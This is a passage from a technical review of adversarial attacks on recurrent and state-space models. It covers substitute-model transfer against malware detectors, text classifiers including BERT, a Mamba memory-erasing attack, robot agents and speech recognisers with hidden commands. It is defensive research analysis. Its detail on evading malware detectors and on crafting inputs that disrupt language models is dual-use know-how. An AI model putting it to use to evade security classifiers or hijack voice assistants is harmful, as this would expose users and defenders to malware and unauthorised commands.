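| H3 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Mamba, RWKV and H3 all update a running state and were more sensitive to noise at the end of the sequence, although H3 much less so. The transformer, which can connect any two positions directly, was more sensitive to noise at the beginning. An attacker with a transformer substitute might use much of a limited perturbation budget on pixels that barely affect Mamba. However, random noise tests measure only sensitivity, and two models can be sensitive to the same pixels even when fooling them requires changing those pixels in different directions.

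Sometimes a recurrent network's gradient is a poor guide for attacking even that network. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) ran white-box attacks on time-series classifiers. On one dataset, a single gradient step changed 36.1% of an LSTM's answers, but ten smaller steps changed only 11.3%. A separate network trained to produce perturbations changed 67.4%, so the LSTM was not robust. On the other two datasets, ten steps worked better than one, as they usually do.

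### When the input is a list of symbols

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only change a word by swapping it for another. Networks for text or program events usually convert each symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives a direction in which to move the embedding, but there is rarely a symbol exactly in that direction, so the attacker has to use the nearest one available.

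This rounding can make an attack fail even when the two models' gradients are well aligned. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the gradients are again (4, 3) for the substitute and (3, 4) for the target, with a cosine of 0.96. The only two replacement words available change the embedding by (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The attacker picks the first because it raises the substitute's loss by 4 − 3 = 1, but it changes the target's loss by 3 − 4 = −1, making the target more confident in the correct answer.

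Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid searching for a nearby embedding. They give each position one entry per symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and a 0 for the rest. The estimated rise in loss from replacing symbol a with symbol b is then

∂J/∂x^(b) − ∂J/∂x^(a)

and a single backward pass ranks every possible replacement. The estimate still assumes a straight slope, while replacing a symbol is a large jump. In their network, which builds a representation of each word from its characters and passes it to an LSTM, changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's representation close to that of "moral". The white-box attack handled these jumps by recalculating the gradient after each change and keeping several candidate texts at once. It fooled the network on 98% of news articles while changing at most 10% of their characters.

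The effect of inserting a symbol is harder to estimate than that of replacing one. If a classifier has a separate input for each position, inserting X at the front of ABCD changes every input, because each letter moves along by one. *HotFlip* treats an insertion as a replacement at the insertion point and at every later position in the word. The shift stops at the end of the word because the network stores each word in its own fixed set of slots.

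Classifiers that cut a long record into windows also limit the effect of an inserted event. Suppose a classifier divides a program's events into blocks of 100 and clears its memory between blocks. An event inserted into the first block can't affect later blocks through the hidden state. It still pushes the 100th event into the second block, the 200th into the third, and so on, but each later block gains and loses only one event. If the classifier instead discards the event pushed out of the first block, the change stays within that block.

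When an attacker inserts a symbol, a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence processes later symbols with the same weights but from a different state, and earlier symbols end up one step further from the end. In the one-unit example, suppose the state is 0.2 and the attacker adds a neutral symbol, one with no effect of its own, at the end. The substitute's state falls to 0.18, while the target's rises to 0.22. The original gradient doesn't show this difference because it describes only changes to symbols already in the sequence.

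An inserted word can also change the meaning of the words after it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The GRU handled both with temporary changes to its state that faded at different rates. A substitute that had learned that "not" affects only two words would incorrectly predict how inserting "not" changes the target's output.

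### The 2016 attack on recurrent networks

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed that gradient attacks designed for feed-forward networks also work on recurrent ones. In a white-box attack, they unrolled the network and calculated its Jacobian.

The attack's main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews, using a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers. For a chosen word in the review, the attack used the Jacobian to find whether each number in the word's embedding should rise or fall to lower the score of the current class. It then replaced the word with the dictionary word whose embedding best matched that pattern of rises and falls relative to the original, and repeated this with other words until the classification changed. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" caused the model to misclassify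 the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

The attack changed the classification of all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. But these were the reviews used to train the LSTM, which classified them with 100% accuracy but only 78.21% of new ones correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviews the network had not memorised. The LSTM also used mean pooling, which gives early words a shorter route to the output, so the experiment wasn't a hard test of whether gradients survive a long sequence. On the other hand, the attack ignored the size of each gradient entry and, as written, used the gradient of the original review throughout, so a less crude attack might have needed to replace fewer words.

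In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small plain recurrent network to turn one sequence of numbers into another, with each output related to an input one or two steps earlier. To change the outputs at steps 5 and 8, they used the Jacobian to find inputs that strongly affected those outputs and had little effect on the others, then altered the inputs at steps 4 and 6. These positions matched the delays built into the data. The researchers showed this in one example and left a quantitative test to later work.

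The paper contains no experiment showing that adversarial examples transfer between recurrent networks, though some later writing credits it with one. According to the paper, adapting the substitute method to recurrent networks "requires additional research efforts, and is left as future work". The following year, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to evaluate transfer for recurrent networks.

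### Measuring alignment directly

The 0.9 and 1.1 example proves that recurrence can misalign two models' gradients, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. The measurements of fading influence can't show this either, because each comes from a single model. Measuring the cosine between the input gradients of two independently trained recurrent or state-space models would answer the question. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. Baronov and colleagues write that models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions, but they don't measure this for their LSTMs. For image classifiers, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports average cosines of just under 0.2.

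The nearest equivalent for recurrent networks is Madhyastha and Jain's *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019). They trained text classifiers ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, then compared the words ranked most important for each copy. On average, 40% to 60% of these words differed between copies. If "most important" means the top fifth, as in several of their comparisons, two random selections would differ by 80% or more, so the overlap was well above chance but far from complete.

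This is only indirect evidence about gradient alignment. Madhyastha and Jain concentrated on attention scores, the weights a network uses to combine words. They found similar instability in the sizes of input gradients, but they plotted those results for convolutional networks and reported that LSTMs mostly behaved the same way. A gradient's size also doesn't show its direction, so two networks can both have large gradients for the same word even though different replacements would raise the loss in each.

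In a much larger comparison, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found strong similarities, but these were in the networks' internal dynamics. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, they trained 2,880 networks on each of three simple tasks, covering four designs and 30 random seeds per configuration. In one task, which required the network to remember three binary values, a typical solution had eight stable states, one for each combination. The pattern of routes between these states was very similar across designs, though the geometry of the hidden states varied much more.

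Different hidden geometry doesn't necessarily hinder an attacker who changes only the input. The shared pattern of stable states matters more, because it suggests that the networks respond to events in similar ways. But it doesn't determine the gradient, since two networks could move between the same eight states and need inputs of different sizes to do so.

The missing measurement would take little computation because, as Demontis and colleagues point out, calculating alignment doesn't require running an attack. For text, researchers would need to compare gradients with respect to the symbols themselves, which *HotFlip* uses, because separately trained networks generally learn different embeddings. Calculating the cosine at each step as well as over the whole sequence would show whether two networks' gradients differ in which positions matter or in what to put there.

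## Measured transfer to recurrent models of programs, text and actions

No one has published gradient cosines for recurrent networks, so the best evidence on whether attacks transfer to them comes from running the attacks. In the largest such experiment, which produced the 99.99% figure, Rosenberg and colleagues trained fourteen types of classifier, eight of them recurrent, to recognise malicious programs and attacked each one using a recurrent substitute.

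### A GRU substitute against fourteen targets

The classifiers work from a record of the events a program generates as it runs, which fall into 314 types. A classifier examines the record in windows of 140 events and labels the whole program malicious if any window looks malicious. Rosenberg and colleagues collected 500,000 programs, half of them malicious. After filtering, they used 360,000 for training and tuning and 36,000 for testing. A fifth of the malware families appeared only in the test set. The researchers built the target classifiers themselves because no commercial detector of this type was available to them.

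The substitute was a GRU with 64 units, half as many as the target GRU. The attacker knew which events the target recorded and how it encoded them, but not what kind of model it was. The attacker started with 70 records, doubled the set five times with Papernot's augmentation loop to get 70 × 2⁵ = 2,240 inputs, and used the target to label each one. Using fewer inputs weakened the attack, and using more didn't improve it.

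These queries would be hard to send to a detector in real use. The encoding uses ones and zeros, as *HotFlip* does, with 314 entries for each event. The loop moves these entries up or down by 0.2, and the resulting numbers, such as 0.8 and −0.2, match no event. As written, the loop needs a target that accepts such numbers directly, as the researchers' own classifiers could.

Each success rate below is the share of detected malicious programs that the target labelled benign by the end of the attack, averaged over three runs.

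| Target | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 97.90% | 100.0% |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 95.58% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 98.26% | 99.99% |
| Two-layer LSTM | 97.90% | 99.31% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.90% | 93.48% |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM | 98.02% | 96.26% |
| GRU | 97.32% | 100.0% |
| Bidirectional GRU | 98.04% | 95.33% |
| Fully connected network | 94.70% | 95.66% |
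| Convolutional network | 96.42% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 98.90% | 99.44% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.10% | 71.45% |
| Linear SVM | 86.18% | 70.90% |
| Logistic regression | 89.22% | 69.73% |

Recurrence gave the targets very little protection. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time even against the most resistant recurrent target, the bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards. Two linear targets and boosted trees, which are non-linear, resisted much better. The random forest is also non-linear but offered almost no resistance.

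The three resistant targets were also the three least accurate, which affects the comparison because the success rate leaves out malicious programs that the target already missed. All the classifiers wrongly flagged about 0.5% to 1% of benign programs, so the SVM's accuracy of 86.18% implies that it missed about 27% of the malicious ones before any attack. Those were probably borderline cases that an attacker would have found easy to disguise. Counting them as successes, about 79% of malicious programs got past the SVM, compared with nearly all for the LSTM. The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to about 21.

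### How much of the success is transfer

The attack keeps checking its progress against the target, so the rates in the table are not first-attempt transfer rates. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same group, allows a rough estimate of those. It reports that the earlier attack used 2,258.4 queries per program against the LSTM. Labelling the substitute's training set accounts for 2,240 of these, which leaves about 18 for checking alterations.

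If every check were equally likely to succeed, an average of 18 checks would imply that each had about a 5% chance. This estimate is crude because alterations accumulate and a long record may need changes in several windows. But it shows that an attack can succeed 99.99% of the time even if it rarely transfers on the first attempt.

The checks can't fully explain the gradient attack's success, because random changes succeeded much less often. Against the fully connected network, random changes succeeded 50.29% of the time, compared with 95.66% when the attacker followed the substitute's gradient. Against the LSTM, the 2018 paper reports that they succeeded between 19.86% and 42.25% of the time, depending on the search method and the number of queries. Those random attacks could use 100 or 200 queries per program, several times the 18 or so checks in the gradient attack. The GRU's gradient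 therefore contained useful information about the LSTM, although a single step was often not enough.

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the length of the target's window. With a window of 100 events instead of 140, success against the LSTM fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Giving the target a second source of information lowered the success rate much more. They added a feed-forward branch to an LSTM to check for 20,000 text strings in the program's file, and trained the combined model on a smaller set of programs. An attack that altered only the events succeeded 45.95% of the time, compared with 96.03% against a model that used only events. When the attack altered both kinds of feature, it succeeded 82.27% of the time.

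### Two explanations for the resistant targets

In their 2017 paper, Rosenberg and colleagues argued that the SVM and other traditional classifiers resisted the attack because the substitute was a GRU. They reasoned that a GRU's decision boundary differs more from an SVM's than from another neural network's, so changes that cross the GRU's boundary are less likely to cross the SVM's.

The 2018 paper provides a way to test this, because its attack uses no substitute. It relies on the target's labels alone, with a budget of 200 queries, and the paper applies it to most of the same classifiers:

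| Target | With a GRU substitute | Without a substitute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.99% | 87.96% | 1.14 |
| GRU | 100.0% | 89.57% | 1.12 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93.48% | 76.04% | 1.23 |
| Random forest | 99.44% | 89.42% | 1.11 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 71.45% | 58.84% | 1.21 |
| Linear SVM | 70.90% | 60.22% | 1.18 |
| Logistic regression | 69.73% | 58.64% | 1.19 |

The same three targets resisted both attacks by similar margins. Their boundaries may well differ from the GRU's, but that can't be the main reason they resisted. If it were, the attack with a GRU substitute should have done relatively badly against them, but its advantage over the other attack was slightly larger for these three than for the LSTM, the GRU or the forest.

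Rosenberg and colleagues gave another explanation in the 2018 paper, arguing that linear classifiers give many events a low weight, so altering one event has little effect on the score. In a neural network, one well-chosen event can change how the network processes the events around it.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 140 contributions of 0.02 each, for a score of 2.8, and labels any window with a positive score malicious. Each event an attacker adds contributes −0.02 and pushes one of the original events out of the window, so the score falls by 0.04 and it takes 70 additions to reach the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small weights make a linear classifier easy to fool, but their attacker could change every feature at once. An attacker who changes a few events at a time benefits much less from small weights.

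This explanation fits the results better, but it has problems. If a classifier has a separate weight for each event at each position, adding one event moves all the later ones and can change many contributions at once. The effect would be small only if neighbouring positions have similar weights. The boosted trees are also hard to explain this way. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that 100 shallow trees behave more linearly than the forest's ten deep ones, but each boosted tree could be ten levels deep, which is enough to combine ten conditions.

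Small weights also can't protect linear classifiers in general. Demontis and colleagues found that linear classifiers of Android apps tended to be easier to evade than non-linear ones, although their attacker could also add only a few features. Their attacker chose the features with the most effect, while both attacks in the table choose positions at random and so may waste many changes where the SVM has little weight. A white-box attack that also chose the best positions would show whether the SVM is robust or only resists attacks that choose positions at random.

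### A substitute designed for recurrent targets

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, chose a substitute that could imitate many recurrent designs, a bidirectional LSTM with attention. It classifies a record using a weighted average of its hidden states. Equal weights give mean pooling, and putting all the weight on the last state gives an ordinary final-state classifier.

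Hu and Tan trained a second recurrent network, the generator, to propose additions to malicious records. The generator has to choose from a list of separate events, and a hard choice would stop gradients from passing back from the substitute, so during training they replaced each choice with a smooth approximation. The target labelled the generator's actual output, the substitute learned from those labels, and the generator learned from the substitute. The substitute therefore trained mostly on the kind of record the attacker would eventually send.

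All six targets were LSTMs. These are their detection rates on malicious programs that neither side had used for training:

| How the target summarises its states | Direction | Original programs | Adversarial programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Forward | 90.74% | 11.95% |
| Final state | Both | 90.93% | 0.95% |
| Mean pooling | Forward | 93.53% | 1.36% |
| Mean pooling | Both | 92.51% | 1.67% |
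| Attention | Forward | 92.45% | 0.51% |
| Attention | Both | 92.99% | 3.03% |

Hu and Tan's test comes closer to measuring transfer than Rosenberg's does. The generator learned from the target's outputs during training, but it didn't keep revising each test program until the target misclassified it. Detection rates were almost the same on the training and test programs, so the changes the generator had learned also worked on new programs.

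The forward LSTM that uses only its final state resisted the attack best. Hu and Tan observed that the substitute had fitted this target poorly, which may be related to how information reaches the output. The other five targets use pooling, attention or a backward pass, which gives early events a short route to the output. The forward LSTM has no such route, so different rates of fading should matter most there, although one target is little evidence for this.

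The dataset had only 180 programs. A fifth of them (36) were used for testing, and about 25 of those were malicious if the split kept the overall proportions. Hu and Tan also tuned the substitute and generator separately for each target, so these results come from a well-prepared attacker. The generator could add an event after every original one, up to doubling the record's length. Without a test of random additions on the same scale, it isn't clear how much of the drop in detection came from the substitute's gradient.

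### Between convolutional and recurrent models

Both malware studies used a recurrent substitute. Two studies of human movement compared transfer in both directions between recurrent and convolutional models, and both found that convolutional models were the better substitutes.

In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) studied models that watch one person's movements and predict how a second person will react. Both the input and the output are sequences of skeletons with 15 joints each. One model was a GRU network and the other a temporal convolutional network, which applies filters along the time axis and keeps no running state. The attacks were targeted. For example, one slightly altered a handshake so that the model predicted a punch in response.

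This task has no class label to check, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if the predicted movement was close enough to the chosen one. They set the tolerance for five of the reactions by asking 82 people when a sequence became recognisable, and used the average for the other three. Tolerances ranged from about 23 for pushing to 93 for kicking, so some targets were much easier to hit than others.

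The attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Attacks on the GRU needed changes of 0.225 to 0.3 in the depth of each joint, on a scale that runs to about 7.8, while attacks on the convolutional network needed 0.375 to 0.45. With changes of 0.375 to 0.45, examples crafted on the convolutional network fooled the GRU more than 80% of the time for almost every chosen reaction. Examples crafted on the GRU fooled the convolutional network about 30% of the time on average, regardless of the size of the change.

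The GRU was easier to fool even in the white-box tests, which explains some of this asymmetry. But at the larger sizes, white-box attacks succeeded nearly every time against both models, so the ratio of transfer to white-box success was still about 0.8 for the GRU and 0.3 for the convolutional network. Koren and colleagues suspect that attacks on the GRU ignore the high-level features that a convolutional network builds between its layers. They did not test this explanation, and with only one model of each type, the difference could also come from something other than recurrence.

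Video classifiers showed a similar asymmetry. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021), Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues altered seven frames of each 40-frame clip by adding noise and slightly shifting pixels. Their targets included an LSTM and a GRU, which both read features extracted from each frame; the image network Inception-v3; and I3D, a convolutional network that processes space and time together. White-box attacks fooled every model on every clip.

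| Target | Crafted on LSTM | Crafted on GRU | Crafted on Inception-v3 | Crafted on I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | | 85.34% | 52.17% | 54.62% |
| GRU | 84.75% | | 51.08% | 49.58% |
| Inception-v3 | 24.36% | 31.03% | | 37.80% |
| I3D | 10.08% | 8.62% | 14.13% | |

The paper contradicts itself about which models in its results are the sources and which are the targets. This section follows the paper's discussion, which reports that transfer from convolutional to recurrent models was better than the reverse and that I3D was the hardest model to fool. Under the other reading, transfer from recurrent to convolutional models would be better. The figures of about 85% for transfer between the LSTM and the GRU are the same under either reading.

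Those two figures are the highest in the table, but they don't isolate the effect of recurrence, because the LSTM and the GRU both received their features from the same pretrained Inception-v3 network. A change to a frame that distorted those features would therefore reach both models in the same form, before any recurrent computation. In Hu and Tan's experiment, by contrast, the substitute and the target learned all their parameters separately.

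### Text classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 models, so the effect of recurrence can be separated from the effects of other design choices. The models classified news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. The attacks replaced words with synonyms, found by greedy search or a genetic algorithm. For each source model, the researchers took 500 examples that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled each of the others.

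These are the averages for news articles with the greedy attack. BERT stands for a family of large transformers that had learned from a great deal of general text before this task:

| Crafted on | LSTM target | Bidirectional LSTM target | Convolutional target | BERT target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
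| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Attacks transferred between the LSTMs and the convolutional networks at nearly the same rate in both directions, 35.3% one way and 34.3% the other. They also transferred about as often from one LSTM to another as from one convolutional network to another. The asymmetry found in the movement studies is therefore not a general property of recurrent and convolutional models, and there is no sign that LSTMs are unusually hard targets for text attacks.

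To find out which design choices matter most, Yuan and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. They then changed one aspect of the substitute at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below that baseline. With the greedy attack on news articles, changing the tokenisation (whether the model reads characters, parts of words or whole words) lowered transfer by 28.6 percentage points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, changing the word embeddings by 8.5, and changing the number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same for film reviews.

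An attacker who correctly guesses that the target is an LSTM could still do badly by guessing wrong about how it splits text. On average, examples crafted on character-based models fooled about a quarter of the word-based models with randomly initialised embeddings, while examples crafted on other such word-based models fooled 45.7%. Replacing a word with a synonym can be a small change for a model that has learned similar embeddings for the two words, even though their letters may be entirely different.

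The attack algorithm also affects how much these choices matter. With the genetic algorithm, changing the tokenisation led to a drop of only 3.0 points on news articles and 4.9 on film reviews, and changing the architecture led to a drop of about 2 points on each. A large difference between architectures under one attack may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the models.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models are hard targets because they spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. Rosenberg's group gave a similar explanation for linear malware classifiers. BERT is strongly non-linear, so if both explanations are right, both kinds of model resist attack because they don't depend heavily on a few items, and linearity is just one way to achieve that. But the BERT models also differed from most of the others in pretraining and tokenisation, either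 of which could have made them harder to fool.

### Attacks on the memory itself

An attacker can also try to disrupt what a recurrent model remembers. In Mamba, the state-space model, each token helps determine how much of the old state the model keeps. The model computes a step size Δ_t from the token and multiplies its state by

A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

where A is a learned matrix with negative entries on its diagonal, so a larger step makes the model forget faster. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, used gradients to find text that makes Mamba forget. The attack lowered the largest of the multipliers in A_t from 0.98 to 0.32. Over ten tokens, a multiplier of 0.98 preserves 82% of a value in the state, while one of 0.32 preserves about 0.001%. Accuracy fell by 42 to 53 percentage points on tests of recall, long documents, mathematical reasoning and code.

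Those figures measure the damage to Mamba's performance, so they cannot be compared with transfer rates. The same text would work on another Mamba model only if it made that model forget too. Each model learns its own rule for turning tokens into step sizes, so two models could perform equally well but forget in response to different text.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer directly on four versions of Dreamer, an agent with a recurrent state that controls a simulated robot from camera images. Dreamer keeps a running estimate of its surroundings, predicts how that estimate will change, and uses it to choose actions. The four versions share this structure and differ mainly in how they learn to represent images.

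The transfer test used one task, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The researchers crafted image perturbations using each agent and applied them to the other three, at sizes from 0 to 0.16. They averaged the score over that range and reported how far the average fell short of the maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the range includes unaltered images, the shortfall would be only about 0.94 even if an attack reduced the score to zero at every other size.

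Perturbations crafted on a version called Dreamer-InfoNCE caused the other agents shortfalls of 0.76 to 0.77 on this scale, while those crafted on the original Dreamer caused shortfalls of 0.55 to 0.56. Random noise caused shortfalls of about 0.18 to 0.40, averaged over ten control tasks. The transferred attacks were therefore probably much more harmful than noise, although the comparison is loose because the noise figures cover other tasks as well. The attacker's choice of substitute also affects how much harm the attack does, even when all the candidates have the same recurrent structure.

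The perturbations had five objectives. Those that lowered the agent's estimate of its prospects or made its choice of action more random transferred best. Those designed to make the agent's running estimate disagree with its own prediction transferred worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks on the estimated prospects and choice of action depend less on the source model. This would make sense if the agents learned similar judgements about the task but stored them differently in memory.

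In separate white-box tests on four tasks, perturbing the first half of an episode did more harm than perturbing the second half. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that early errors persist in the agent's memory. The effect could also be partly physical, since an arm pushed off course early stays off course even if the agent's memory recovers. Perturbing every second image still did substantial damage, but perturbing every fourth did little more damage than random noise, so a few unaltered images seem to be enough for the agent to correct its estimate.

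## Speech recognition, where transfer nearly vanishes

The best evidence that recurrent targets resist transfer comes from speech recognition. Recurrent malware detectors and text classifiers were about as easy to mislead as other networks. But in 2020, *SoK* tested 17,243 altered recordings on speech recognisers other than the ones they were made to fool, and none of the recordings produced the sentence the attacker wanted. Those recognisers were recurrent, but they also had to output whole sentences, which a malware detector does not. Later experiments suggest that having to output sentences matters more than recurrence.

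### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of sound-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. The recognisers in most attack research up to 2022 turned these readings into words in four steps.

1. The recogniser cuts the recording into overlapping frames, each about 20 milliseconds long.
2. It summarises each frame as a short list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency, a filter rescales the result to match human hearing, a logarithm compresses differences in loudness, and a cosine transform keeps the components that carry most of the information.
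3. A neural network, usually with a recurrent layer, reads the frames in order and gives every character a probability at each frame.
4. A decoder looks for the most probable text. It merges repeated characters and then removes a special blank symbol, so "hhe-ll-lo" becomes "hello".

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a text t and looks for a change δ to the recording x that minimises

J(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖

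where J is the substitute's loss for that text and c sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. J is small only when the substitute finds the whole text probable, so the attack has to control the network's output from the first frame to the last.

### Identical training, no transfer

*SoK* gave the attacker almost every advantage by training nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser with a recurrent layer, on the same audiobook recordings with the same settings. Only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, differed. *SoK* then altered 98 recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly to produce 11 phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". No altered recording made another copy output the chosen phrase or include it among its ten most probable transcriptions.

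They then trained more copies that also shared the seed, and still no attacks transferred. They attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even identically configured models end up with different decision boundaries.

The 17,243 recordings came from 98 × 11 = 1,078 pairings of an original recording with a phrase, and the attack saved about 16 versions of each pairing on average, so they are not independent attempts. But no successes in 1,078 pairings is still a very low rate, even though the substitute and target had the same design, features and training data.

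Attacks did transfer when the researchers chose a much easier target, the transcription that the recogniser already ranked second most likely, rather than a malicious phrase. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet changes to the audio transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. For the third most likely transcription, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. So these recurrent recognisers share some weaknesses, but not enough for a transferred attack to make one output an unrelated sentence.

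### Taking a recogniser apart

Abdullah and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. They started with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 weights, a plain recurrent layer instead of an LSTM, and a vocabulary of nine spoken digits.

They trained five copies of each version with identical settings, including the seed. They altered only recordings that all five copies recognised, and targeted each of the other digits in turn. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and every 50 steps they saved the example if the substitute gave the target digit with more than 99% confidence. This produced 4,050 examples, probably from about 405 separate runs. The attack penalised large changes but did not limit their size, which favours the attacker.

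| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer | Accuracy | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 95% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits as input | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% | 95% | 94% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% | – | – |
| 30 words in place of nine | 19% | 92% | 87% |
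| Sequences of four digits | 4% | 95% | 86% |

The row for handwritten digits doesn't show that attacks on images transfer poorly, because Abdullah and colleagues turned each image into a list of 16,384 numbers and fed it through the audio pipeline, MFCCs included, so neighbouring pixels ended up far apart. In a separate test, they trained small networks of similar size that read handwritten digits as pictures and gave one label, and every targeted example transferred. That rate isn't typical of image classifiers, since Liu's group found targeted rates of at most 4% between large photograph classifiers.

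Removing the MFCCs helped the attacker. Abdullah and colleagues think MFCCs act as a kind of regularisation, which helps a recogniser learn smoother decision boundaries that resist transferred examples. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, a sign that the later steps were exploiting quirks of the substitute.

### What the recurrent layer explains

Replacing the recurrent layer raised transfer from 42% to 88%. This is the most direct experimental evidence that recurrence hinders substitute-model attacks, but two other results limit what it can explain.

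The transfer rate was 99% for recognisers that chose one of nine digits. They kept the recurrent layer and the MFCCs, and differed only in their output from the recognisers that produced a sequence of characters. Removing the recurrent layer could have raised the rate by at most one percentage point for the single-label recognisers, whereas it raised the rate by 46 points for those with sequence output. In this experiment, recurrence made a large difference only in combination with sequence output. The malware detectors attacked by Rosenberg's group and by Hu and Tan were also recurrent networks that gave one verdict, and they were also easy to mislead.

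Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of wav2letter, a large convolutional speech recogniser, on about 1,000 hours of speech. The copies had no recurrent layers, yet none of the adversarial examples transferred between them, so recurrence isn't necessary for transfer to fail.

The 88% is hard to interpret because replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one changed two things at once. In a recurrent layer, a change to one frame can affect the characters at many later frames, whereas the convolutional layer uses only nearby frames, so an attacker can set each character almost separately. Transfer may have risen because the gradient no longer passed back through time, or because the frames became more independent. A layer that connects distant frames without recurrence, such as transformer attention, would have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include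 one.

These models are also much simpler than real recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues expect LSTMs and GRUs to reduce transfer further because they have more weights, but they tested only the plain recurrent layer. Because they changed one part at a time, they could not measure the parts' combined effect in a full-sized recogniser, which has millions of weights and handles long sentences and a huge vocabulary.

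### Why a whole sentence is hard to transfer

A targeted attack on a sequence has to succeed at many frames. Suppose the target must output the attacker's chosen character at 20 frames, and the attack has an independent 95% chance of transferring at each one. The chance that it transfers at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 frames, it is 0.6%.

Real frames aren't independent, and an attack that works on one frame may be more likely to work on the next, which improves the attacker's chances. The decoder also tolerates some errors, since losing one of several repeated characters leaves the word unchanged. But the same calculation for words comes close to the rate Abdullah and colleagues measured. A single digit transferred 42% of the time, so four independent digits would all transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time. The measured rate for four-digit sequences was 4%.

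A transfer rate of zero can also hide a lot of partial transfer. "Open the door" has 13 characters, counting spaces. If each character transferred independently half the time, all 13 would transfer together once in 8,192 attempts on average. *SoK* had 2,253 recordings aimed at that phrase, so at that rate it would probably have seen no successes.

A larger vocabulary also reduces transfer, because the target has more words it can output instead of the one the attacker chose. Increasing the vocabulary from 9 to 30 words cut transfer from 42% to 19%. Part of the fall may have come from the copies agreeing less often on ordinary recordings, but agreement dropped by only five percentage points.

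Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested whether attacks with more precise goals transfer less well. They first used a classifier of small photographs, with no recurrence and no sequences. The attacker had to make the model rank k chosen labels highest, in a set order, such as "car", then "bird", then "frog". With k = 1, more than 30% of attacks transferred. As k rose, the rate fell to about 10%, which they treat as chance, although the attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the model used to craft them.

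They then tried a less precise speech attack. They trained five small Conformers, recognisers that combine convolution with attention, and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcription. The target still produced a sequence, but the attacker had to control only one word of it. On average, 18% of these attacks transferred.

A longer output makes it harder for an attacker to force a chosen sentence but easier to cause at least one error. If each of 15 words has an independent 10% chance of being transcribed incorrectly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

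### The case for overfitting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2021 survey, also called *SoK*. They argued that the 2020 examples failed to transfer because they were fitted too closely to one copy of DeepSpeech, and that more robust examples would transfer. They used the same basic attack but added simulated noise while crafting each example, so that it had to keep working under distortion.

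Their substitute was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and they tried to hide ten everyday commands in two-second clips of songs. Five of the commands transferred to at least one other system:

| Command | Examples that worked on the substitute | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
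| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
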